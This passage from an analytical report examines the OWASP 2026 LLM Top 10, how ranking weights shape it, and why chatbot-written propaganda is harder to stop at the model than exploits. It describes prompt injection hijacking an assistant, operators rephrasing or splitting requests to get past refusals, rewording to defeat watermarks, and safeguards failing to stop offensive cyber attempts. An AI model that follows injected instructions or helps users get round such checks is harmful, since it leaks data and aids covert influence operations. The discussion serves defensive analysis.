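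The practitioners' vote carries three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted the list to remain a consensus and feared that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differed widely.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 |
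| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 |

Invicti and an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP both give this order. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* has a different order from fourth place down, with Misinformation eighth and Unbounded Consumption last. But according to the article's text, Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Improper Output Handling fell to tenth, so the table is almost certainly wrong.

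The rankings by practitioner vote and by incident count differed most for Prompt Injection and Misinformation. Practitioners ranked Prompt Injection first, though it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation had the widest gap on the list, near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, yet it moved up only two places. OWASP uses "misinformation" mostly to mean a model's own mistakes, so the high incident count is little evidence about propaganda.

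Infosecurity Magazine reports that belief and evidence corresponded closely for Sensitive Information Disclosure. In a September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the two agreed most clearly on Excessive Agency. Zenity supports the project and its business is securing agents, so it has an interest in that entry's rise.

Some of the changes in rank come from OWASP's new definitions of Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption. A lower rank also doesn't necessarily mean that the risk fell. Improper Output Handling dropped five places even though OWASP had broadened it. Advait Patel, who created a tool within OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because everything above it had become more urgent.

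### How the weights decide the order

Suppose each threat has a vote score *v* and an incident score *d*, both between 0 and 1, and that votes have the weight *w*. A simple way to combine them is

score = *wv* + (1 − *w*)*d*

In a hypothetical example, threat A worries everyone but seldom appears in the records, so it scores 1.0 on votes and 0.1 on incidents. Threat B scores 0.6 on votes and 1.0 on incidents.

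| Weight on votes | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.775 | 0.70 | A |
| about 69% | 0.72 | 0.72 | Tie |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.80 | B |

The threats are the same in each row. Lowering the weight on votes from 75% to 65% changes which one ranks first, and someone could prefer either weight without a very strong reason.

When votes carry 75% of the weight, recorded incidents have little effect on the rank of an entry that voters strongly favor. A threat with full marks from voters and no recorded incidents would still score 0.75, and a rival with a perfect incident score would need more than 0.67 on votes to beat it. If OWASP combined its scores in roughly this way, no entry could overtake Prompt Injection unless it was both common in the records and nearly as popular with voters. Misinformation was common in the records but unpopular with voters. If threat B scored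 only 0.2 on votes, it wouldn't catch threat A until the weight on votes fell to about 53%.

The ranking also depends on how the analyst converts counts into scores. Suppose A has 100 recorded incidents and B has 1,000. Dividing each count by the larger one gives the scores of 0.1 and 1.0 above. But an analyst might use logarithms to keep one huge category from dominating the rest, and A's incident score would then be log 100 / log 1,000, or 0.67. With equal weights, A now scores 0.83 overall and B 0.80, so A ranks first again.

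A ranking can also depend on who is surveyed. OWASP asked people who build and defend AI applications. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts from many fields about every kind of global risk. They ranked misinformation and disinformation second in severity over the next two years, behind economic confrontation between states, and cyber insecurity sixth. Misinformation and disinformation had ranked first the year before.

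The two polls hardly contradict each other, since the Forum's question covers all false content, whether or not a machine wrote it, and OWASP's concerns software. People also tend to vote for the threats they deal with. A security engineer works mostly on injections and may never encounter propaganda on the job. The Forum's respondents read the news, where false stories get more attention than badly configured assistants.

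### Does good defence hide the injections?

OWASP argues that few clean injection exploits reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent them, so the count understates the danger. This reasoning is sound in other fields. For example, measles is rare where nearly everyone is vaccinated, but the low number of cases doesn't mean vaccination is unimportant.

But several things have to happen before an injection becomes a record:

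recorded injections = *a* × *s* × *r* × *f*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that succeed, *r* is the share of successes that are noticed and reported, and *f* is the share of those reports classed as prompt injection. OWASP's explanation is that *s* is small. If *f* is 1, a million attempts with a success rate of 0.01% and half the successes reported would produce 50 records. A thousand attempts with a 10% success rate and half the successes reported would also produce 50, as would 50,000 attempts with a 10% success rate and only 1% of the successes reported. In the first case the defenders are doing well, in the second the attackers are making few attempts, and in the third 4,950 successful attacks go unreported.

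The evidence for a very small *s* is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which attacks worked against every model, though entrants knew more about their targets than a stranger would. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than the models are learning to detect them. His claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that the count is low because defences are working.

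Wilson's remark and OWASP's explanation could both be true if the defence happens outside the model. A hijacked assistant that can't send files or spend money does no damage that anyone would record. But Excessive Agency is not rare in the records, as it should be if companies restricted their assistants this way. Perhaps careful companies do, and the recorded incidents come from careless ones. Agents can also do damage without an attacker, so Excessive Agency incidents need not be rare just because recorded hijackings are.

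*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, when defences against injection were much less developed. It recorded prompt injection 11 times, always in research or testing. If defences were the main reason for the low numbers, there should have been more real attacks before those defences matured. More likely, few assistants at the time could do anything worth hijacking. Marchal and colleagues warn, however, that attacks on models may often happen without publicity, which would make *r* small.

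The way incidents are filed can also make prompt injection look less common than it is. At the water company, the person writing the report might know that the assistant had sent out the reservoir files but not why. A classifier would put that report under Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency, the second and third entries, instead of under injection. The lower count for injection would not be due to defenses against it.

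Misinformation, by contrast, is often visible to the people it affects. When a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented, the other side can look them up and point out that they don't exist. Part of the gap between the two entries may therefore come from how visible each problem is.

A larger problem is that the defence explanation could justify a high rank for any threat. If a high count is evidence that a threat is serious and a low count is evidence that people are fighting it, no count could lower its rank. The claim needs evidence other than the count. Companies could publish how many injections they block, or researchers could compare similar organisations with strong and weak defences. If OWASP is right, those with weak defences should have many more recorded injections.

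Prompt Injection may still deserve first place because the flaw is so hard to repair, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo argues in ReversingLabs. But the difficulty of repairing the flaw doesn't show how much damage it has done.

### What the incident counts leave out

Marchal and colleagues found priorities very different from those of OWASP's voters. They identified 191 cases of misuse using a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, along with their own keyword search. They recorded the goal behind each tactic where they could.

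| Goal | Times recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from products and services | 51 | 20.5% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Extending the reach of a message or brand | 9 | 3.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% |
| Everything else | 22 | 8.8% |

Opinion manipulation ranks first, and cyberattacks hardly appear. Nearly nine in ten cases exploited the systems' normal capabilities. The researchers found only two real-world compromises of a system, neither of which resembled the thefts that security teams worry about. One involved a tool that lets artists poison their images against unauthorised training, and the other involved a chatbot for people who wanted uncensored answers.

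Marchal and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of cases, but the table's entries add up to 249, more than the number of cases, because they count pairings of a tactic with a goal. A campaign that impersonated a politician, invented supporters and forged a document would count three times, so goals that people pursue with many tactics at once look more common than they are. Influence campaigns often combine tactics, so counting each case once might have given them a smaller lead.

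Opinion manipulation's lead also depends on the researchers' decision to count scams separately from other ways of making money. A combined category would have 96 entries, or 39%, and opinion manipulation would come second. There are good reasons to separate the two, since selling a badly written travel guide isn't the same as stealing someone's savings, but counting entries can't determine which grouping is right.

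The ranking also covers audio and video, so it doesn't rank threats from language models specifically. Where the researchers linked a tactic to a medium, only 78 of 258 links were to text. Impersonation, the most common tactic, had 56 links, 49 of them to audio or video. A cloned voice of a president may be a worse problem than a machine-written article, but it shows little about what ChatGPT contributes to propaganda.

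News coverage also biases the count. The researchers suggest that faked people and faked evidence may attract more attention than other misuse because of their broad effect on society. Newspapers report a deepfake of a party leader the day it appears. A company whose assistant leaked its files would rather not disclose the leak, and a covert campaign isn't counted until someone discovers it.

OWASP's collection is newer and about forty times as large, but it can't show whether opinion manipulation has since become more or less common, because OWASP has no category for an influence campaign that uses a chatbot as intended. Opinion manipulation was one of the most frequent categories in the count by Marchal and colleagues. They counted deliberate misuse and excluded mistakes with no identifiable culprit, such as hallucinations. Those mistakes put Misinformation near the top of OWASP's records.

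The word "incident" also means different things in different sources. An entry in a vulnerability database may describe a flaw that a researcher found and a company fixed before it harmed anyone, while an incident in a news archive has usually harmed someone or at least reached an audience.

### Severity thresholds

Ranking threats by frequency understates the importance of rare disasters. A thousand frauds a year at £5,000 each cost £5 million. An attack with a 1% chance of happening in a given year and a cost of £1 billion has an expected annual cost of £10 million, although it would be absent from most years' records. AI companies' safety frameworks address this second kind of harm. They set a threshold of severity and list the threats that meet it, without ranking them.

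The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Under OpenAI's risk framework, a capability now has to meet five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

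These units largely determine how the threats rank. A cyberattack on power stations could reach either figure. Fraud can't easily do so, however common it is. Older Americans reported losing $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, with and without AI, which is far below the dollar threshold. The harm from propaganda is hard to measure in dollars or deaths. If a covert campaign changed the result of an election by a few thousand votes, many people would call it a severe harm, but nobody could say how many dollars it had cost. The harm is also hard to describe as immediate, because it tends to build up slowly, or as irreversible, because opponents can answer a false claim.

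OpenAI still addresses persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse like those that exposed Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the new framework for its clearer categories and its attention to newer dangers, such as models that evade safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

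OpenAI's strictest safeguards depend on this list. In *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards for it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model that was unusually good at changing voters' minds would not trigger comparable safeguards. OpenAI was already rewriting that version in August 2026, though *Path to Astra* still linked to it.

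Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. DeepMind said it added the threshold because its own research had identified ways in which generative AI manipulates people and ways to evaluate them. The addition came within six months of the other company removing persuasion from its list, and nothing suggests that the technology had changed direction in between.

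The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies signing the safety chapter must always assess for their most advanced models. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and cyber offence. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It includes manipulation because of the danger to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

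Much of the disagreement with OpenAI is over how to measure harm. The EU's AI Act covers damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a manipulated public debate can qualify without any deaths or any estimate in dollars. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework doesn't track it.

DeepMind's threshold concerns what a model can do over a series of interactions with someone, and the EU's definition also stresses long conversations. This focus fits the experiments in which a chatbot persuaded people better than a written message did, but it fits the known influence operations less well. The French agency's articles, for example, involved no conversation with readers. A company could test its model's persuasiveness thoroughly before release and still learn little about whether the next campaign would get into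 a newspaper.

This gives OpenAI a fair argument for relying on investigations, which can find a campaign whether or not the model is especially persuasive. But investigations only work once the model is in use, and only if the company can see the accounts, so they don't help against an open model on a private computer or a company that biases its own chatbot. A test before release could give some warning in those cases, so using both approaches is better than using either alone.

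### When governments edit the list

Governments also decide which threats appear in official frameworks, and their reasons may have little to do with incidents or severity. In July 2025 the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, along with references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to climate change. The stated aim was to protect free speech and make AI systems objective.

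The administration's concern has some basis. Officials can label opinions they dislike "misinformation", and a company that wants to please a regulator might train its model to avoid lawful but unpopular views. A definition that covers only demonstrably false claims, for instance, can limit this danger. Removing the word addresses the danger more completely, but it also drops ordinary errors and foreign influence campaigns.

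The practical effect would depend on how NIST carried out the instruction. It could delete every use of "misinformation" from its generative AI profile but keep the Confabulation and Information Integrity categories. If it also removed Information Integrity, the profile would have no category for the water company's fake newspaper.

NIST's framework is voluntary, but others build on it. A compliance department that uses OWASP's mapping to the framework, for example, will look for the risks listed there. A company that operates in both Europe and the United States could face a European code that requires it to assess manipulation and an American framework that does not cover it.

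### Ranking by what a defender can change

A company with a limited budget can rank threats by how much loss it could prevent for the money. If *L* is the expected yearly loss from a threat, *q* the share of that loss a defence would prevent and *c* the yearly cost of the defence, the net benefit of the defence is *qL* − *c*.

Suppose the water company expects to lose £30,000 a year to injected instructions. A filter that costs £12,000 and stops half of the loss has a net benefit of £3,000. Limits on what the assistant can read and send might stop 80% for £4,000, a net benefit of £20,000, so the company should start with the limits. Ranking by net benefit therefore puts Excessive Agency above Prompt Injection, even though all of these losses begin with an injection.

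OWASP's advice follows the same logic, although its ranking doesn't. The project tells developers to stop trying to build a model that can't be fooled and instead make sure that fooling it doesn't break anything important.

In ReversingLabs, Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis. He thinks an AI system needs plenty of freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it may make it both less capable and less secure. He would invest in noticing failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That may suit mistakes a company can reverse, such as a wrong calendar entry. It is less convincing for the reservoir files, because learning from a leak doesn't make the leaked information secret again. The formula can account for part of his objection if *c* includes the useful work that a restricted assistant no longer does.

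Social engineering ranks high on this basis, since a phone call can stop a large payment. The fake newspaper ranks low because *q* is close to zero for almost anything the water company could buy. The company can publish a denial, but it doesn't control the chatbot that wrote the articles, the website that published them or the networks that spread them. This ranking would put propaganda last even if the story about the wells harmed the company more than the theft and the fraud combined.

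## Why propaganda is harder to stop at the model than an exploit

The water company can't do much about the fake newspaper, but the developer of the chatbot that wrote the thirty articles may be better placed to act. It could train the model to refuse such requests or have a classifier check the output. Defences built into a model or its filters are called model-level mitigations. Five arguments suggest that these work less well against propaganda than against exploits, though some of the arguments also apply to exploits.

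### What a fix needs

To fix a fault, an engineer needs a rule that the fault violates, a test that shows the violation, and a change that prevents it from recurring. Engineers have all three for SQL injection, but for prompt injection they have the rule, the test, and a change that only partly prevents it.

| What a fix needs | SQL injection | Prompt injection | Propaganda written by a chatbot |
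|---|---|---|---|
| A broken rule | A visitor's text must not act as a command | Outside text must not override the operator's instructions | Often none, since the user asked for lawful text and got it |
| A test that shows it | Enter the same text again | Send the same attack many times and count the successes | Find out who ordered the text and what they hid from readers |
| A change that removes it | A parameterised query | Training makes success rarer, but no known change rules it out | Refusing the text would also turn away honest authors |

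The water company's engineers could email the brochure to a test copy of the assistant a hundred times, count how often it sent out the files, then change something and count again. Nobody can test the thirty articles this way, because a local reporter with the same files might have asked for nearly the same articles. The false claim about the wells comes closest to breaking a rule, but the reservoir doesn't exist yet, so neither the model nor a filter could look up whether it had poisoned anything.

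### When honest and covert authors ask for the same text

A filter has to infer from a text whether its author is deceiving someone. Bayes' rule shows how much the text can contribute:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | covert) / P(text | honest)

Here P(text | covert) is the probability that a covert operator would request this text, and P(text | honest) is the probability that an honest user would. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a covert operator, so the odds that a given user is covert are 1 to 9,999 before reading the text. If both kinds of user are equally likely to request the text, the fraction equals 1 and reading it doesn't change the odds. A more intelligent filter wouldn't help, because the text contains no information about which kind of user requested it.

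Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that misuse in general is hard to stop at the model. Their main example is phishing. An email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment is an ordinary office email. The harmful part is the attachment, which isn't in the model's input, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They add that a model that never wrote anything false could still help a disinformation campaign, because the operator could have it summarise real news accurately and then add the misleading context separately. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did.

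Investigators at AI companies face the same difficulty. In October 2025 OpenAI described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. It therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. This is an account-level mitigation, which judges conduct over time and acts on the account. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator may have hundreds of queries and can compare them with a campaign that has already appeared online.

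A Kenyan case that Anthropic calls GTG-54004 shows how little a request can reveal. The operator had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others said the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from OpenAI about a banned operator's return to ChatGPT, so the text alone hadn't exposed the campaign.

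But the brand tweets also pretended to come from ordinary people, so the case compares two kinds of deception. A filter could have stopped both by refusing any request to make a batch of posts look spontaneous. Such a rule would also turn away a few honest users, such as a teacher preparing an exercise on fake reviews, but far fewer than a ban on praising ministers would.

Covert operators also give themselves away more often than the argument assumes. The program behind the Bangladeshi fake news operation was named "fake_news_3.py". The Iranian propagandists told Claude which institutions they worked for. Another operation, which Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used a standing file across hundreds of sessions to tell Claude about a coordinated operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. Few honest users would write such instructions, so a filter that checks them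 along with the requested text can use them as evidence of a covert operation. Claude refused some requests, including one from the radio station in the Central African Republic to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

Automation may weaken the argument further. An operator who wants an agent to run a campaign with little supervision has to tell it the audience, the cover story and usually the purpose. Someone who withholds this context has to do more of the work by hand. In 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, few operators could delegate this much of the work to an agent.

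*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, agrees that some safeguards belong outside the model but objects to blanket statements that rule out either model-level or external safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, but political articles seldom fall into that class.

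### A hundred accounts in a million

Covert operators are rare, which makes them hard to filter out accurately even with good evidence. If 100 of a service's million accounts belonged to covert operations, a detector that flags 99% of covert accounts and 1% of honest ones would flag 99 covert accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Covert accounts | Honest accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
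| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are covert. A company that banned every flagged account would ban 101 honest users for every covert operator. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the flags to be correct.

These numbers are invented, but covert operators do seem to be rare. OpenAI reported disrupting just over 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Some networks had many accounts, and the count excludes any networks OpenAI missed.

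People trying to resist abuse can also trigger false alarms. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them. A filter that blocked every conversation containing a scam message could therefore be wrong three times out of four, and would mostly block potential victims. Similarly, a filter for propaganda could block a journalist who asks a chatbot to translate a piece of it.

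Detection is still useful when covert accounts are rare, because a company can check the flagged accounts again. If a second detector were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 98 covert accounts and 100 honest ones flagged, few enough for a person to review. But two detectors that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check needs different evidence, such as payment details or login times. An investigator can get this evidence, but a model answering a request usually can't.

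Attacks are also rare in the data that injection filters check, since most of the emails an assistant reads contain none. But the filters' developers have a large advantage because they can write the attacks themselves, so they know the right answer for each test and can measure how often the filter is wrong. The only covert propaganda accounts available for testing are ones that somebody has already caught. A detector that finds 99% of those may find a far smaller share of the rest.

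### The limits of detecting machine-written text

Another approach is to detect whether a machine wrote the text, regardless of the author's purpose. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do this.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. For any property a text might have, one can compare the probability that a machine-written text has it with the probability that a human-written text does. TV is the largest such gap. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The bound is

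AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof relies on the fact that being flagged by a detector is itself a property of a text. A detector that flags a share *f* of human texts can therefore flag at most *f* + TV of machine texts, or all of them if *f* + TV exceeds 1. The AUROC is the average share of machine texts flagged as *f* goes from 0 to 1, so averaging that maximum over *f* gives the bound.

If TV is 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only slightly better than guessing. The last column of the table applies the same bound to a detector that is allowed to flag at most 1% of human texts.

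| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts it can catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

On the service with a million accounts, a detector facing a TV of 0.1 would catch at most 11 of the 100 covert accounts, with the same 9,999 false alarms. This assumes that the detector classifies each account from a single text and that all the honest users write their own texts.

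Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as models improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the larger versions produced text closer to human writing. But the estimate required a drastically simplified vocabulary, and nobody knows the true TV for current chatbots. Training a chatbot to be helpful may also give it a recognisable style, which would increase TV.

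A detector often has more than one text to examine, since a social media account may have a long history of posts. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove that if human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of posts needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is measured between single posts, so halving it requires about four times as many posts.

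For example, suppose a phrase occurs in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human ones. If nothing else distinguishes them, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and a single post is poor evidence. A detector that flags accounts using the phrase in more than half their posts would be wrong about 16% of the time with 100 posts per account, and about 1% of the time with 500. A 1% error rate would still produce roughly 10,000 false alarms among a million human accounts, and reducing it to 0.01% would take nearly 1,400 posts per account.

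The example assumes that the posts are independent, but posts by one author on one subject resemble each other, so each adds less information than the calculation assumes. An operator with a thousand accounts can also post only a little from each, in which case the investigator first has to work out which accounts belong together.

### Watermarks and signatures

Developers can make their models' text easier to recognise. In a popular form of watermarking, software sorts the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, depending on the text so far, and makes the model favour green ones. Readers don't notice, but a program that can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens. If each list holds half the tokens, a human text should be about half green. The chance of a human using 150 or more green tokens in a 200-token passage is less than one in a trillion. Sadasivan and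 colleagues cite a test on news articles in which this method caught 99.8% of machine text with 1% false alarms. This result doesn't violate their bound, because a watermark can push TV close to 1.

A watermark helps only if whoever runs the model applies it. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that every major model would need one, because a propagandist could otherwise choose a model without it. This is almost impossible to enforce with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run them with software that leaves the watermark out. Rewording the text can also weaken a watermark, and a forger who has learned the pattern can make human writing look machine-made. A developer could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and search it for matches, but that would mean storing its users' private conversations.

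Signed provenance instead lets honest publishers identify themselves by attaching a digital signature that shows who issued an article and whether anyone has changed it since. As long as most honest text is unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence of anything. Signatures are also usually stored in a file's metadata, so they are lost when someone copies the words into a post. Anthropic found that operators already remove metadata from material before delivering it.

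Neither technique can show that a text is deceptive. Many honest people use chatbots to draft or polish their writing. If the publisher of the Port St. Joe Star had known that ChatGPT worked on the column by the supposed freelancer "Ervin B. Hoskins", he still wouldn't have known that the writer didn't exist. If the newspaper had signed the column, the signature would have been genuine. A propagandist who writes every word by hand would pass any test for machine text.

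### Leaving an ability out of the model

A developer can also try to make its model bad at the harmful task. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the environments where the model practises tasks, but kept general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of cyber capability.

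On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, while a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% and a rival open model from DeepSeek 85.7%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed less than 10 points of what would have been a 57-point gain over Kimi K3. Hacking relies heavily on programming, which Moonshot had good reasons to keep.

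Even this partial remedy depends on separating hacking material from the rest of the training data. Guides to breaking into computers are a fairly distinct kind of text. Persuasive writing is harder to separate because it includes speeches, sermons, charity appeals, letters of complaint and any essay with a thesis, and a model trained without these would write poorly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that models persuaded people more when told to use facts and evidence, so making a model less persuasive would also mean making it less informative. A developer can decline to train a model specifically to persuade, but an ordinary model that writes well and can supply many facts will still be persuasive.

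Propaganda also doesn't require a new model. In Goldstein and colleagues' 2021 experiment, GPT-3's articles were already nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. Hackers gain more from the newest model, because programmers repair many of the flaws that older models can find. Holding back a new model's hacking skills can therefore give defenders time. No comparable repair makes readers resistant to propaganda, so an old model that writes passable columns will remain useful to propagandists for as long as someone keeps a copy.

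Open weights make both refusals and omissions from training data less reliable. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. According to AsiaOne, the developer also loses much of its ability to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards. Those safeguards may already have been weak. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by American and British government evaluators. Leaving material out of training should last longer than a trained refusal, because someone who wants the skill back has to find the material and teach it to the model, but there is no comparable material to leave out for propaganda.

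Moonshot points out that open models also help defenders, because more organisations can use them to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. So even with hacking, where a developer can remove some of a model's ability, it isn't obvious how much to remove.

### Who decides what counts as propaganda

The owner of a computer system can set its rules. If a bank decides that no outside email may trigger a refund, any refund triggered that way is against the rules, whether or not the sender deserved the money. Public debate has no owner to set its rules, and much propaganda is lawful opinion. A company whose model refuses to write it is deciding which opinions people can get help expressing.

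A request for an article arguing that a water company's reservoir is a waste of money could come from a farmers' group, an opposition councillor, or a rival company posing as an invented residents' association. Only the rival is running an influence operation, and its claim that the reservoir wastes money may still be true.

Anthropic defines influence operations by their intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, and says that they typically conceal their origin. Intent and origin are facts about the author, so someone has to investigate the author before applying the definition. In the operation that Anthropic links to Emirati officials, Claude wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council and kept any mention of the Emirates out of both speeches. Giving testimony to the UN is legitimate, and some of what the speeches said may have been true, but they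 were deceptive because they hid whose interests they served.

A developer can avoid judging opinions by writing rules that apply to every political side, such as bans on forging government documents, impersonating real people and passing off invented stories as news. These rules would cover the documents that Claude helped forge in the Central African Republic, the impersonation of the Iranian activist and the Bangladeshi operation's fake news. They wouldn't cover praise for a Kenyan minister, and might not cover the French agency's slanted versions of real reports. Applying them also takes some judgement, since novels and satire contain invented news too.

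Operators can often adjust to such rules. In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised one document as political defamation, and the operators negotiated milder wording. The refusal may still have helped if the milder version did its target less harm. But each compromise moves the text closer to ordinary criticism of a politician, which a developer has less reason to refuse.

### Prompt injection has no complete fix either

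The contrast with exploits is unconvincing because developers can't fix all exploits. David C doubts, for example, that they will ever fully fix prompt injection.

Some of the arguments about propaganda apply almost unchanged to prompt injection. The sentence "send the contract to Anna" doesn't show whether its author is authorized to give that instruction, just as a newspaper column doesn't show who paid for it. Developers also can't remove the ability that the attack exploits, because a model that couldn't follow instructions would be useless.

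The context argument also applies when criminals use a model to attack other computers. OpenAI found that its models refused openly malicious requests from a Russian-speaking group, which then asked for pieces of code that also had innocent uses. The argument therefore applies to any request that doesn't reveal its purpose, and both hackers and propagandists make many of these.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat prompt injection as a separate problem and think that their argument applies to it less strongly. One good reason for the distinction is that the software that fetches an email can record that it came from outside, even if the model then treats it as an order. An operator can therefore apply David C's rule and lower the assistant's privileges without detecting whether the text is an attack. A reader of the fake newspaper has no such record of where an article came from, and the publisher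 deliberately provides a false source.

Rules against exploits are also less contentious than rules against propaganda. The water company can forbid its own assistant from emailing files to strangers without anyone else's agreement, and a mistaken block delays a message rather than suppressing an opinion.

### Limiting what an attack can do

Operators control their own systems, so they can limit the damage from attacks they can't prevent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that limiting damage is OWASP's main advice on prompt injection. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes similar guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Before an organisation connects an agent to real data, it should decide who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The guidance also recommends least privilege, which means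 giving the agent only the access its task requires.

The effect of a limit is easy to calculate. The most an operator can lose is

maximum loss = number of attacks × success rate × largest loss per success

If fraudsters send a bank's assistant 10,000 emails, 1% of them work, and the assistant can refund up to £500 without approval, the bank could lose £50,000. Lowering the limit to £10 reduces this to £1,000. To get the same result by improving the model, the developer would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.02%. The lower limit also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as the attacker can't change it.

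Nobody can limit how many people may repeat a story or restrict what they do once they believe it, and a government with that power would itself be dangerous. Social networks can remove an account or slow the spread of a post, but only on their own services and often after many people have seen it.

Containment is imperfect for exploits too, since it can't undo a leak and it makes assistants less useful. Some propaganda also passes through a system that somebody controls. A newspaper can refuse a column by an author it can't trace, and the company behind a chatbot can make the chatbot attribute a doubtful claim to its source.

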